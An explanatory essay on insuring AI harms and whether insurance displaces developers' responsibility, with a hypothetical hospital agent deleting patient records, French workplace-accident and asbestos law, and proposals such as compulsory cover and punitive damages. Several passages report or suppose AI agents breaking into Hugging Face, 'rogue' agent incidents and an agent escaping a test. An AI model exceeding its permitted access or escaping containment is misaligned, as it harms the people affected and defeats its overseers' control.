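# Insurance for harms caused by advanced AI, and whether it displaces the developer's responsibility

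## What do insurance, liability and responsibility mean when an AI system does harm?

In insurance, many people or companies each pay a small, certain sum so that the few who suffer a large loss do not bear it alone. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else. Liability insurance, which most people know from car insurance, pays what the insured person or company owes to others. Lawmakers have been asking for about a decade whether the same tools suit harm from artificial intelligence. *Insuring AI* (Lior, 2022) cites a 2017 European Parliament resolution on robots that discussed both compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

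The debate intensified in July 2026, when experimental agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. Later that month, Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, complained that the basic question of who should pay when models cause harm still had no answer.

Responsibility for harm may involve more than paying for it. If the French philosopher François Ewald was right that insurance treats harmful events as accidents for a group to share, whereas a court would look for someone at fault, then insurance could compensate the victims and also excuse the company. That would matter for frontier developers, the few companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether it would happen depends on what "responsibility" means. The word covers several things that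 tend to occur together in an ordinary accident, and an invented accident makes them easier to distinguish.

### An accident with patient records

Suppose a regional hospital buys an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, from a frontier developer. The hospital uses it to remove duplicate records from the patient database. In the spring of 2027, the agent merges the files of patients with similar names and deletes the originals. One man's file no longer lists his penicillin allergy, so doctors give him penicillin and he spends two weeks in intensive care. About forty other patients get the wrong treatment, or get the right one too late. The hospital spends $3 million rebuilding its records. Losses from the patients' injuries total $12 million.

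Nobody meant any harm, but the hospital and the developer both bear some blame. The hospital let the agent delete files without a human check, and its last backup was nine days old. The developer had seen similar deletions in a test and responded by adding a line to the manual.

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) would class this as a capabilities failure, because the agent was not good enough for the job. The paper distinguishes this from misalignment, where a system that could do the job pursues a conflicting goal, and from misuse, where a person directs the system to do harm. On its reading of US law, developers and providers will generally be liable for failures of capability and alignment, and users for misuse. But a user who knew an agent's limits and deployed it unreasonably can also be liable, and that could include the hospital.

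### What the patients would have to prove

Negligence liability requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The patients would argue that a careful hospital keeps fresh backups, and that a careful developer repairs a fault it has already seen. They would also have to show that the carelessness caused their injuries and that the defendant could have foreseen those injuries. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, expects difficulty with all of these points in cases involving AI agents. Causes are hard to trace through a chain of developers, deployers and users, and without settled standards for building agents, a court has little basis for judging what care is reasonable.

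The hospital would be unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming the agent. Haykel describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a bereaved passenger about reduced fares, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

Under strict liability, whoever causes harm is liable for it, without proof of carelessness. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is liable for anyone the animal hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. Product liability is less strict. A seller pays only if the product was defective, so the patients would still have to show that something was wrong with the agent, but not that anyone had been careless in making it. American courts reserve the stricter form for "abnormally dangerous" activities,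 meaning unusual ones that carry a high risk even when people take reasonable care. Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in that class because some of its risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever a developer does.

Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work. Weil and colleagues also mention that courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents acting for a designer or a user. The hospital might then owe the patients money for the agent's mistake, much as it would for a clerk's.

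Under a no-fault scheme, a fund or an insurer pays victims without asking who was to blame, often in place of a lawsuit. The man with the allergy would prove his injury and its connection with the agent, be paid, and perhaps never learn about the line in the manual. Haykel calls such schemes the "net", to distinguish them from the "stick" of lawsuits and the "carrot" of immunity for companies that accept audits or disclose how their systems work.

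### Whom can victims sue today?

In the United States, the answer comes mostly from state case law. The patients could sue the hospital, the developer or both. Haykel writes that courts tend to class standalone software as a service, which blocks a product liability claim against the developer, but he sees signs that they may be changing their approach.

The hospital could try to recover its own $3 million from the developer, if their contract allows it, and here geography matters to an almost comic degree. Say that a jury puts half the fault on each side. By Haykel's count of state rules, in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia the hospital gets nothing, since even one per cent of fault bars a negligence claim. In ten other states it also gets nothing, because the bar falls at 50 per cent. In 35 states it gets $1.5 million. (South Dakota has a rule of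 its own.)

OpenAI has become the main test case for these questions. Eight state attorneys general sued it on 14 October 2026, in suits that *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes as separate but coordinated. The suits rest on consumer law. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that each accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. California's attorney general has sued over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous technology without the necessary safeguards (*DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, tv3.lt). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that all the main laboratories face.

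Private plaintiffs in the United States have sued AI developers, alleging negligence, wrongful death and a defective product. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* summarises one case, in which the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide blame ChatGPT's replies to him. OpenAI responds that his misuse of the product caused or contributed to the harm. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported in late November that OpenAI had also asked a Florida federal court to dismiss claims over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law does not recognise them. No one yet knows how often such plaintiffs will win.

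The legal position would be different if the hospital were in Turin. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. According to the European Parliament's summary, *AI liability directive*, it would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality and let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) records that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and that the formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025. Each country's own law therefore still governs fault-based claims.

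Italy has since filled part of the gap at national level. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives anyone harmed by an AI system a right to evidence, a presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability act in October 2026, and the centre-right answered that Europe needs less regulation.

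The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved it by a day, so older guides differ. An AI agent released in November 2026 would stay under the 1985 directive, and the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years. National implementation is also uneven. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) puts Germany well ahead of Spain.

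The new directive helps the patients. Software counts as a product, even when a company supplies it as a cloud service, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. The patients must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court will presume the defect if the developer fails to hand over relevant evidence, and it can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The developer can rebut these presumptions. It cannot use its contract with the hospital to limit what it owes the patients, and the hospital's stale backup does not reduce the patients' claim against the developer. The developer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but that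 is hard to argue when its own test revealed the fault.

The hospital gets much less from the directive, because only natural persons can claim and it excludes data used for professional purposes. To recover its $3 million, the hospital would have to rely on its contract or on national fault rules.

### Who is insured, and for what?

The hospital may hold insurance against its own losses, which pays for rebuilding the records whether or not anybody is liable. The developer may hold liability insurance, which pays the patients only what the developer legally owes them. Lior concludes that a system of liability insurance needs liability rules, since businesses will not buy the policies otherwise.

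The price of a policy is the premium. The deductible is the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays, and the policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. If a loss is *L*, the deductible is *d*, and the limit *m* applies only to the part of the loss above the deductible (policies vary on this), then the insurer pays the smaller of *L − d* and *m* for any loss greater than *d*. For example, if the developer has a deductible of $1 million and a limit of $10 million, the insurer pays $10 million of the patients' $12 million. The developer pays the other $2 million, made up of the $1 million deductible and the $1 million above the limit.

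The members of a risk pool pay premiums in advance so that all of them share the losses of a few. If 1,000 hospitals each have a one per cent chance of losing $3 million in any year, the insurer should expect about ten such losses, or $30 million, so each hospital pays $30,000 plus the insurer's costs and profit. If the accidents are independent, the number will usually fall between four and sixteen, and a modest reserve covers the bad years. But if all 1,000 hospitals run the same AI agent and it fails everywhere on the same night, the losses total $3 billion, far more than the premiums and reserve can cover. Insurers call these correlated losses, and Weil and colleagues expect them where many applications depend on a few developers' models.

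Once the hospital's insurer has paid, it may have a right, called recourse, to recover the money from whoever caused the harm. The developer can therefore still end up paying for the hospital's records, but to the insurer, which is better equipped than the hospital to pursue a legal claim.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A hospital with full cover, for example, might neglect its backups for days or weeks. Partly to counter this, insurers use deductibles and offer lower premiums to customers who meet safety standards.

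Having no insurance can also make a developer less careful. If a start-up with $2 million in the bank had built the agent, it could pay only a sixth of the $12 million the patients are owed, and its owners would have no more to fear from an accident of that size than from a $2 million one. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay the full damages and so isn't fully deterred by them. This is a practical concern. According to Kahn, the chatbot company Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in the autumn of 2026. Haykel lists it among the defendants in suits over harm to users, though the filing alone does not settle what its claimants will get. Compulsory liability insurance is one remedy, because it secures money for damages before an accident happens.

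### Four parts of responsibility

When people say that the developer was "responsible" for the night at the hospital, they may mean any of these:

| Part | Meaning | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| The duty to pay | Owing compensation for the harm | The developer owes the patients $12 million |
| The incentive to take care | A reason, before any accident, to spend effort on preventing it | The developer repairs the deletion fault because an accident would cost more |
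| The duty to answer | Having to explain one's decisions and open one's files to those entitled to ask | The developer hands over its test logs and says who approved the release |
| Blame | The judgement that someone acted wrongly | People conclude that a line in the manual was a shabby way to treat a known danger |

A company can be liable without being to blame. If the developer had tested the agent thoroughly and still missed a defect it could have found, it would owe the patients in Turin just as much, and the court would not have to find any wrongdoing.

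A person can also be held responsible for a harm while an insurer pays for it. SBS's *잇따르는 AI 사고…보험업계, 개발사 CEO의 배상 책임 검토*, a Korean report that relays the *Financial Times*, cites the head of UK claims at the insurance data company Verisk, who holds OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ultimately responsible for the Hugging Face attack because the business lacked control. According to the same report, if OpenAI has directors' and officers' insurance, which covers executives against lawsuits over how they run a company, it could claim on that policy for losses from a suit against Altman. No court has yet ruled on whether executives are liable for what their company's AI does.

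The duty to answer can also be separate from the duty to pay. In October 2026 Anthropic, another frontier developer, revealed months-old incidents involving one of its own agents. Kahn reports that the White House responded by ordering frontier developers to disclose any known case of "rogue" AI immediately, an obligation that applies even before anyone claims damages. Conversely, in the hospital case, the developer's insurer could settle with the forty-odd patients within weeks, before any judge had asked for the test logs, leaving them with compensation but no explanation. A developer may also have a reason to take care without being liable, since fear of losing its hospital customers could lead it to repair the agent even where no court would make it pay.

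Lior recommends insurance partly because it can avoid disputes over liability and "blame-placing", and partly because insurers can insist on safety standards before they agree to cover a company. If Lior is right, a single insurance policy might weaken one part of a developer's responsibility while strengthening another. The question is therefore which of the four parts insurance removes, reduces or strengthens, rather than whether it displaces responsibility as a whole.

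## Did responsibility disappear once workplace accidents were insured?

In France, lawsuits over employers' fault almost stopped for a century after 1898, then returned in their thousands. Ewald's history *The Birth of Solidarity* (2020, first published in French in 1986) treats the law of 9 April 1898 as the moment when insurance replaced fault. The law made work accidents a "professional risk", a cost of the trade that employers covered whether or not anyone had done wrong.

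If Ewald is right, French courts should rarely have needed to ask who was to blame for workplace accidents once they were insured. For most of the twentieth century, they rarely did. But the law contained an exception, which asbestos victims later used to get courts to consider blame again.

### The bargain of 1898

Laws of this kind, known in English as workers' compensation, are based on an exchange. *La faute inexcusable de l'employeur en santé et sécurité au travail* (2026), from Travail & Sécurité, the magazine of France's workplace safety institute, describes the French version, which is still in force. An injured worker receives sick pay, and a lump sum or pension if some disability remains, without proving that the employer did anything wrong. In return, the worker gives up the right to sue the employer for full damages.

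Teissonnière (2003), in *Contentieux civil*, stresses how much workers gave up. He represents asbestos victims, so he is not neutral. In his account, the scheme compensated workers only for lost capacity to work, not for pain, and then halved that amount.

Suppose a weaver earned 1,000 francs a year and an accident cut her earning capacity by 30 per cent. She lost 300 francs a year, and the scheme paid her 150. Winning a lawsuit might have brought her the full 300. Leaving aside legal costs and damages for pain, the scheme was worth more to her on average if her chance of winning was below one half.

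For much of the nineteenth century, a French weaver hurt by her employer's loom probably had a weak case, because she had to prove that her employer was at fault. Her case became much stronger in 1896, when the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held employers liable for injuries caused by things in their possession, even without fault. This is why Teissonnière considers the law passed in 1898 a step backwards for workers.

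The same ruling helps explain why many employers supported accident insurance. Melinda Cooper, who edited the translation of Ewald's book, writes in her introduction that the ruling threatened employers with a flood of lawsuits. Fixed payments gave them a cost they could forecast. Many already bought private insurance against court awards, so the method was familiar. Some business interests also hoped that social laws would prevent revolution. Under an older, paternalistic approach, employers provided schools and clinics and forbade workers to organise, but this had not prevented a massive strike at Le Creusot in 1870.

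Isabela Mares points out in *Workplace Accidents as Social Risk* (2003) that accident insurance had an unusual origin. It grew out of a crisis in private law, whereas insurance against old age, sickness and unemployment supplemented or replaced poor relief. Ewald calls the accident law a "Pyrrhic victory" for employers, because the unions could take up social insurance for their own ends.

### The exception for inexcusable fault

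The law of 1898 left one way back to the employer's conduct. If an accident resulted from the employer's *faute inexcusable*, or inexcusable fault, the worker received a larger payment. The statute did not define the term, so the Cour de cassation did so in July 1941, in a case brought by a widow named Villa. (Most accounts date the ruling to the 15th, but Travail & Sécurité gives the 16th.)

A worker had to establish all five parts of the definition: the fault was exceptionally serious, it came from a deliberate act or omission, the person at fault should have been aware of the danger, there was no justification, and the person did not intend to cause harm.

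Few workers managed this. F. Meyer's commentary on the Cour de cassation's *Société Valeo contre Consorts X* (2002) reports fewer than 400 successful claims a year, compared with 750,000 work accidents. Until 1970, injured workers could not turn to the criminal courts instead, because judges did not let them join a prosecution as civil parties, the status that allows victims in France to take part in a trial and claim damages.

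For decades, employers could not insure against a finding of inexcusable fault. A French law of 6 December 1976 let them insure against the inexcusable fault of managers who ran safety on their behalf, and gave victims compensation for more kinds of loss. Since 1987, employers have also been able to insure against their own inexcusable fault. Philippe Plichon, a lawyer for employers, told a French Senate inquiry into asbestos, which reported in 2005, that a penalty had become an insurable risk. He said the 1976 law followed the detention of a manager at a subsidiary of the state coal company after a fatal accident.

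This supports Ewald's account better than the law of 1898 does. Lawmakers had kept a place for blame in the scheme, but by 1987 employers could insure against the cost of that too. A group of deputies in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, has since proposed changing one word of the social security code so that employers must, rather than may, buy this insurance.

### The asbestos rulings of 2002

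Serge X, as the court papers call him, worked during two periods between 1953 and 1964 for Ferodo, a company that processed asbestos and later became Valeo. In 1997 he fell ill with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that is typical of asbestos exposure. He sued for inexcusable fault but died before the case ended, and his widow and children continued it.

Valeo argued that no employer could have known of the danger before 1976, when mesothelioma was added to the official list of asbestos diseases. It also complained that it was unfair to expect a company to produce evidence of precautions taken more than thirty years earlier, and that the appeal judges had never asked whether its fault was exceptionally serious.

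The Cour de cassation rejected these arguments on 28 February 2002. It issued 29 asbestos rulings that day, though Andeva's *A great victory for asbestos victims… and all occupational disease victims* (2002), a press release from the victims' association, counts 30. The court repeated the same principle throughout. An employer owes its workers a duty of safety under the employment contract, and a breach is inexcusable if two things are true:

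- the employer was aware, or should have been aware, of the danger to the worker;
- the employer did not take the measures necessary to protect the worker from it.

The definition no longer required exceptional seriousness. Meyer found this odd, since simple carelessness might now count as "inexcusable". The new test does look much like negligence, because it depends on what the defendant could have foreseen and what care it took.

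Employers could not easily claim ignorance under this test. Thébaud-Mony (2020), in *28 de febrero de 2002*, traces the first French warning about asbestos to 1906, when a labour inspector published an article on deaths at a Ferodo factory in Normandy. Teissonnière lists further medical reports from 1930 and 1954, and studies from 1956 and 1960 that established that asbestos causes cancer. But one widow lost her case against the steelmaker Sollac that day because the health insurance fund had found that her husband was not directly exposed to the dust.

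On 11 April 2002, the court extended the same definition from diseases to accidents (Cour de cassation, 2002). According to a commentary from the legal publisher Dalloz, the court's highest level, the full court, endorsed the definition on 24 June 2005 and accepted that the employer's fault need only be a necessary cause of the harm, so mistakes by the victim or other people do not excuse the employer. Since October 2020, the judges have based the duty on the labour code instead of the employment contract, but the two-part test remains.

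The victim still has to prove both parts. A radiographer lost in 2004 because her employer had followed the rules on medical monitoring and the company doctor's advice. Another worker lost after slipping on ice in the company car park. But if someone had already warned the employer of the risk that caused the injury, the law automatically treats the fault as inexcusable. It also presumes inexcusable fault, unless the employer proves otherwise, when a temporary worker in a dangerous post has not received the required safety training.

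The Sénat's 2005 report cites an estimate of about 1,500 judgments on inexcusable fault in asbestos cases. In Condé-sur-Noireau alone, former workers had brought more than 700 cases and won them all. The workers still did not get everything that an ordinary lawsuit could bring. Naegelen and Warsmann, two deputies who introduced a bill on the subject, wrote that the code still denies full compensation to victims of inexcusable fault.

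Fault therefore returned to the courts while the insurance scheme stayed in place, with the same automatic payments. This counts against the idea that insurance by itself had kept fault out. Five demanding conditions, which judges wrote in 1941 and could rewrite in 2002, had done much to exclude it. But these conditions were not wholly separate from the insurance, because judges wrote them for a scheme designed to avoid lawsuits, and looser conditions would have defeated that purpose.

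### Baker: responsibility moves to institutions

Tom Baker, an American scholar of insurance law, offers a different reply to Ewald in *Risk, Insurance, and (the Social Construction of) Responsibility* (2002). He holds that transferring risk also transfers responsibility. People who turn to an insurer for protection hand over some responsibility to it, and the insurer acquires duties that did not exist before. On this view, responsibility has moved, and finding it means examining the institutions that now hold it.

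The French scheme has several such institutions, which can demand money from an employer even though it no longer has to face most injured workers in court. When a court finds inexcusable fault, the local health insurance fund pays the victim and then recovers the money from the employer or its insurer. If the employer is insured, another public fund can charge it a higher contribution for work accidents.

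Those bodies may not always have done their job well. Teissonnière recalls that in the first two years of the asbestos litigation, the health insurance funds often argued on the employers' side, against a finding of inexcusable fault. In December 2000, Parliament created a compensation fund for asbestos victims, known as FIVA, which pays them without a trial and can then pursue the employer in their place. Thébaud-Mony reports that in 2017 FIVA paid out €338.7 million and recovered €23.2 million through the social security courts, or about 7 per cent. This figure is rough, since money recovered in one year may relate to payments from another, and 28 per cent of the people compensated did not have a recognised occupational disease. But it is low enough to suggest that the fund seldom used its right of recourse.

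Employers had backed the fund. In Thébaud-Mony's view, they hoped it would separate asbestos victims from other injured workers and limit findings of inexcusable fault, much as employers in 1898 had preferred fixed payments to lawsuits.

The state acquired new responsibilities too, and failed to meet them. A 1977 decree limited asbestos dust in workplaces. The Sénat found that, as a result, trade unions began to ask only for the decree's enforcement, and some workers felt safe and took no particular precautions. Meanwhile, dust levels in shipyards were 100 to 1,000 times the limit. On 3 March 2004 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held the state liable for failing to prevent these risks. It found the state at fault both before 1977, when no specific rules existed, and afterwards, when the rules were inadequate and late.

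Baker's account fits these events well, and better than the claim that responsibility vanished. It also identifies the danger that other people may stop watching an employer once an institution takes over the job, and that decades can pass before a court examines the institution's own conduct.

### Beck: some hazards are too large to insure

In *Risk Society*, published in the same year as Ewald's history, and in *Gegengifte* two years later, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck accepted that industrial society had learned to manage accidents through insurance. But he argued that nuclear, chemical and genetic technologies had created dangers that insurance could not manage. An insurable accident happens at a particular place and time, to a limited number of people, and money can make up for at least part of it. A nuclear disaster might have no such limits, and private insurers would not cover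 it in full. Beck also thought that the rules of proof, which require a particular culprit and a clear chain of causes, let everyone involved escape responsibility. He called this "organised irresponsibility".

Ewald wrote in *Insurance and Risk* that nothing is a risk in itself, but anything can be one, depending on how people analyse the danger. The sociologist Mitchell Dean used a similar argument against Beck. If risk is a way of making events calculable, no hazard is incalculable by nature, and an insurer's refusal to cover one shows only that nobody has yet found acceptable terms.

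Asbestos tests both views. After the 2002 rulings, insurers cancelled policies wherever they could, and Plichon told the Sénat that asbestos was no longer insurable. Claude Delpoux, of the French insurers' federation, was more careful. He said an insurer can cover a risk only if it can foresee how much it may have to pay, which is very hard when a single cause may injure a huge number of people. Insurers still covered the risk of inexcusable fault, as long as the contract capped their payments, including the total for claims that shared a cause.

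With a cap, the insurer still has to judge how likely a claim is, but it knows the most it could have to pay, even if nobody can estimate the total harm. So Dean is right that a suitable contract can make a frightening hazard insurable. But the contract does this by leaving any harm above the cap for someone else to bear, and Beck was worried about that harm.

Insuring workplace accidents did not stop French courts from holding employers responsible for asbestos exposure. Constructions mécaniques de Normandie, a shipbuilder in Cherbourg with about 350 employees, had exposed 2,200 workers heavily to asbestos between 1966 and 1978. By 2005 it faced 110 claims. No insurer would cover it, and the courts found inexcusable fault against it every time. For a worker left completely disabled, the social security system charged an employer €600,000 to €700,000 on average, and a finding of inexcusable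 fault added between €110,000 and €300,000. Plichon predicted that one or two cases of mesothelioma would put the company out of business. A finding of fault therefore did not guarantee that the company would survive to pay.

### Ewald changes the emphasis

Ewald later took a more favorable view of insurance. *The Values of Insurance* (Ewald, 2019), first published in French in 1998, presents the history of insurance as a history of modern morality. Behrent (2019), in *Introduction to François Ewald's "The Values of Insurance"*, calls this account triumphalist. Ewald argued that insurance, once suspected of encouraging recklessness, promotes personal responsibility while meeting obligations to society, and concluded that a society founded on insurance is "terribly virtuous".

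This is less of a reversal than it seems. In the liberal thought that Ewald's earlier book describes, accidents tested a person's foresight. A prudent person prepared for them, and buying insurance is one way to prepare. If responsibility means providing for losses, buying insurance is responsible even when nobody investigates the cause of an accident. But that is a narrow sense of the word. Although an employer who insured against his own inexcusable fault in 1990 had provided for his victims, he was still to blame for leaving asbestos dust in the air.

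By 2002 Ewald was more worried about dangers that science could not measure. *The return of Descartes's malicious demon* (Ewald, 2002) distinguishes three ways of thinking about security. In the nineteenth century, people were responsible for their own losses and could buy insurance if they wished. Under solidarity, the welfare state's model, insurance became compulsory and universal. The newest model is precaution. The title refers to Descartes's thought experiment about a deceiver so powerful that one must doubt everything. Ewald's point is that people now consult science less for its knowledge than for the doubts it raises. The language of risk had relied on scientific expertise to describe every kind of insecurity. Precaution brings back uncertainty and creates a new duty for people whose decisions may cause harm.

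The asbestos cases did not depend on a duty of precaution, because judges asked what an employer should have known, and evidence of the danger went back to 1906. Under a principle of precaution, they might ask what the employer should have suspected. The Sénat's report quotes an adviser to the Conseil d'État who took that step in a 1993 case, writing that scientific certainty is not a necessary condition for acting in the face of a deadly risk. The difference matters for frontier developers because their models may pose dangers that do not yet have a long record of evidence. A company could pass the 2002 test because a danger was not yet known, and still have failed in its duty of precaution. Ewald expected insurance to survive this change in a new form.

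### What the workplace schemes removed

The *duty to pay* survived, but it was shared between employers, who paid as a group through their contributions, and workers, who bore whatever losses the fixed payments didn't cover. An individual employer could still have to pay after a finding of inexcusable fault, although from 1976 an insurer might pay instead. Company structure could also distance a corporate group from the duty. Saint-Gobain, the building materials group, told the Sénat's inquiry that its former asbestos business, Everite, existed only to deal with lawsuits from former employees.

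The schemes probably weakened the incentive to take care, but people who agree on this disagree about why. Pierre Sargos, who presided over the 2002 rulings, blamed the certainty of compensation. He wrote in 2003 that it had encouraged the idea that safety measures were not worth their cost as long as victims received something for their injuries. Teissonnière blamed the low payments. Contributions also depended on each workplace's record, but asbestos diseases took decades to appear, and by then the factory had often closed or changed hands. Higher payments and better-designed contributions could restore the incentive without any change to automatic compensation if Teissonnière is right, but they would not be enough if Sargos is. The Sénat's report contains no accident figures that would settle the disagreement.

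Blame became rare but remained possible, because the category of inexcusable fault existed throughout. After 2002, judges applied it to asbestos employers so often that a finding may have come to carry less stigma.

Insurance weakened the *duty to answer* the most. A worker who receives an automatic payment has no hearing at which to ask the employer what it knew, and very few workers brought the exceptional kind of claim that would have given them one. Criminal trials might have provided that hearing, but nine years after asbestos victims filed their first criminal complaints in 1996, none had led to a trial. Witnesses had forgotten, suspects had died, and time limits had expired. The Sénat noted that even victims who had received compensation often saw a criminal case as their only way to find out who was responsible. FIVA did not help them find out, because its reports do not name the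 employers. Some former workers at Amisol, an asbestos textile factory, said they did not want to "exchange justice for a cheque" and refused to apply to the fund.

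## Which proposals would make AI developers liable and insured?

Most of the proposals in this section hold the developer liable and require it to carry insurance so that it can pay. The French law of 1898, by contrast, gave injured workers insurance in place of a lawsuit.

The plans differ mainly in the size of accident they are meant for. The invented accident with the patient records cost $15 million, which an ordinary liability policy could cover. If an AI agent shut down a country's power grid, the damage might cost ten thousand times as much, and nobody sells a policy that large.

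### Compulsory insurance for everyday accidents

In a resolution of 20 October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to insure that liability. "Operators" included companies that kept a system running as well as those that used it, so the proposal could have applied to a developer that sold access to its model as a service.

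The proposal would have capped an operator's liability at €2 million for all the deaths and injuries from a single operation of a system, and the victims would have shared that sum in proportion to their losses. If the hospital's agent had counted as high-risk, the patients would have had to seek most of their $12 million under other laws.

Michael Faure and Shu Li, in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance* (2022), urged caution about requiring insurance while insurers might be unable to offer it. If no insurer will sell the policy, a duty to insure works as a ban, and insurers decide who may operate. The Commission's 2022 proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, included neither strict liability nor compulsory insurance.

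### Insurers in place of auditors

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is less worried about insurers having that power. He writes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that the system is working if a company has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium for what it is doing.

He argues against a rival plan, in which the government licenses private auditors and developers hire them to certify that their models are safe. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such auditors. SB 813, a California bill, would have given some protection from lawsuits to developers who met a private body's standards.

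Weil objects that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities could shop around for a lenient credit-rating agency, and he expects AI developers to do the same with auditors. A regulator could withdraw the licences of lax auditors, but it would need to know enough about AI to recognise them, and governments turn to private auditors because they lack that knowledge. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That would rule out a bonus for a good report, but an evaluator might still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

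An insurer loses money if it assesses risks too leniently. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned. Weil wants insurers with the same motive to assess AI developers. Under his plan, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent. The insurer would base the premium on how much computing power the developer had used to train its models, how the models had performed in safety tests and how widely customers used them, and would charge more where the evidence was limited.

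Each policy would last a year and cover the developer's whole business instead of a single model. The insurer would reassess the risk whenever the developer began a new frontier training run or released a model that anyone could download and run. The developer would get no immunity in return for carrying insurance.

Weil thinks the government could fill its role without any expertise in AI, which is probably too optimistic. An insurer will examine a developer much more closely with $5 billion at stake than with $50 million, and someone has to choose the amount. Still, estimating how much damage an accident could do is easier than certifying that a model is safe.

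The premium is also a poor measure of losses that the insurer could not pay. Insurers can be judgment-proof too, and one with $1 billion in capital has no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion loss from a $100 billion one. Weil concedes this and says that, for losses beyond its capital, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

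### Punitive damages for a near-catastrophe

To address the largest losses, Weil would also use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter. They would apply when a developer caused a modest harm that could easily have become a catastrophe. Weil and colleagues combined punitive damages with strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses of AI.

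Suppose an agent escapes from a test and does $5 million of damage before engineers stop it, and that one in every thousand such escapes would end in a disaster costing $1 trillion. No court could collect that much afterward. But if courts charged $1 billion for each of the other 999 escapes, developers would pay about $1 trillion in total and would have a reason to take the danger seriously before a disaster happened.

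The weak point is that a court would have to estimate the figure of one in a thousand. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up, expects these estimates to vary greatly from case to case. He suspects that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety. He also thinks that the awards might violate the US constitution's guarantee of due process, and that small harms that are reliable signs of larger ones may be hard to find.

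The Hugging Face attack partly answers the last objection. It involved weakened safeguards and a failure to contain the agents, and Weil says the gravest scenarios would involve the same failures. But the attack does not show how often such failures would lead to catastrophe, a number Weil's calculation depends on.

It also matters whether a developer could insure against the punitive damages. Weil and colleagues expect that insurers might cover liability for near misses. The developer would then pay for the penalty through its premiums, much as employers in France could for their own inexcusable fault after 1987. Some US states, including California and New York, do not allow insurance for punitive damages, so a developer there would have to pay them itself.

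### How the US pays for a nuclear accident

Trout's first model comes from nuclear power. In the early days of the industry, American insurers offered no cover for reactors. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has amended many times since. The act now pays for an accident in layers:

1. **The operator's insurance.** The operator of a large commercial reactor must carry $500 million of liability insurance for each site. It buys this from American Nuclear Insurers, through which a group of insurance companies share the risk.
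2. **Payments from all operators.** If the damage exceeds $500 million, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the excess, including those that had nothing to do with the accident. Each can owe up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, this layer holds nearly $16 billion.
3. **Congress.** The operators' liability stops there. Congress has undertaken to consider what further compensation the victims need, but has not promised any particular sum.

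Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage. The insurers pay the first $500 million. The operators of 95 reactors split the other $4.5 billion, paying about $47 million per reactor over two years. A company with a well-run reactor in Arizona would therefore pay about $47 million for an accident in Pennsylvania.

Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident, so lawyers call these payments retrospective premiums. No operator has ever had to pay one. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the most serious at an American commercial reactor, cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer.

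Before the second layer existed, the government promised in 1957 to cover up to $500 million above the private insurance, in exchange for a fee. Operators' payments gradually replaced this promise from the 1970s. Trout notes that the fee depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not reduce it by running a reactor more carefully.

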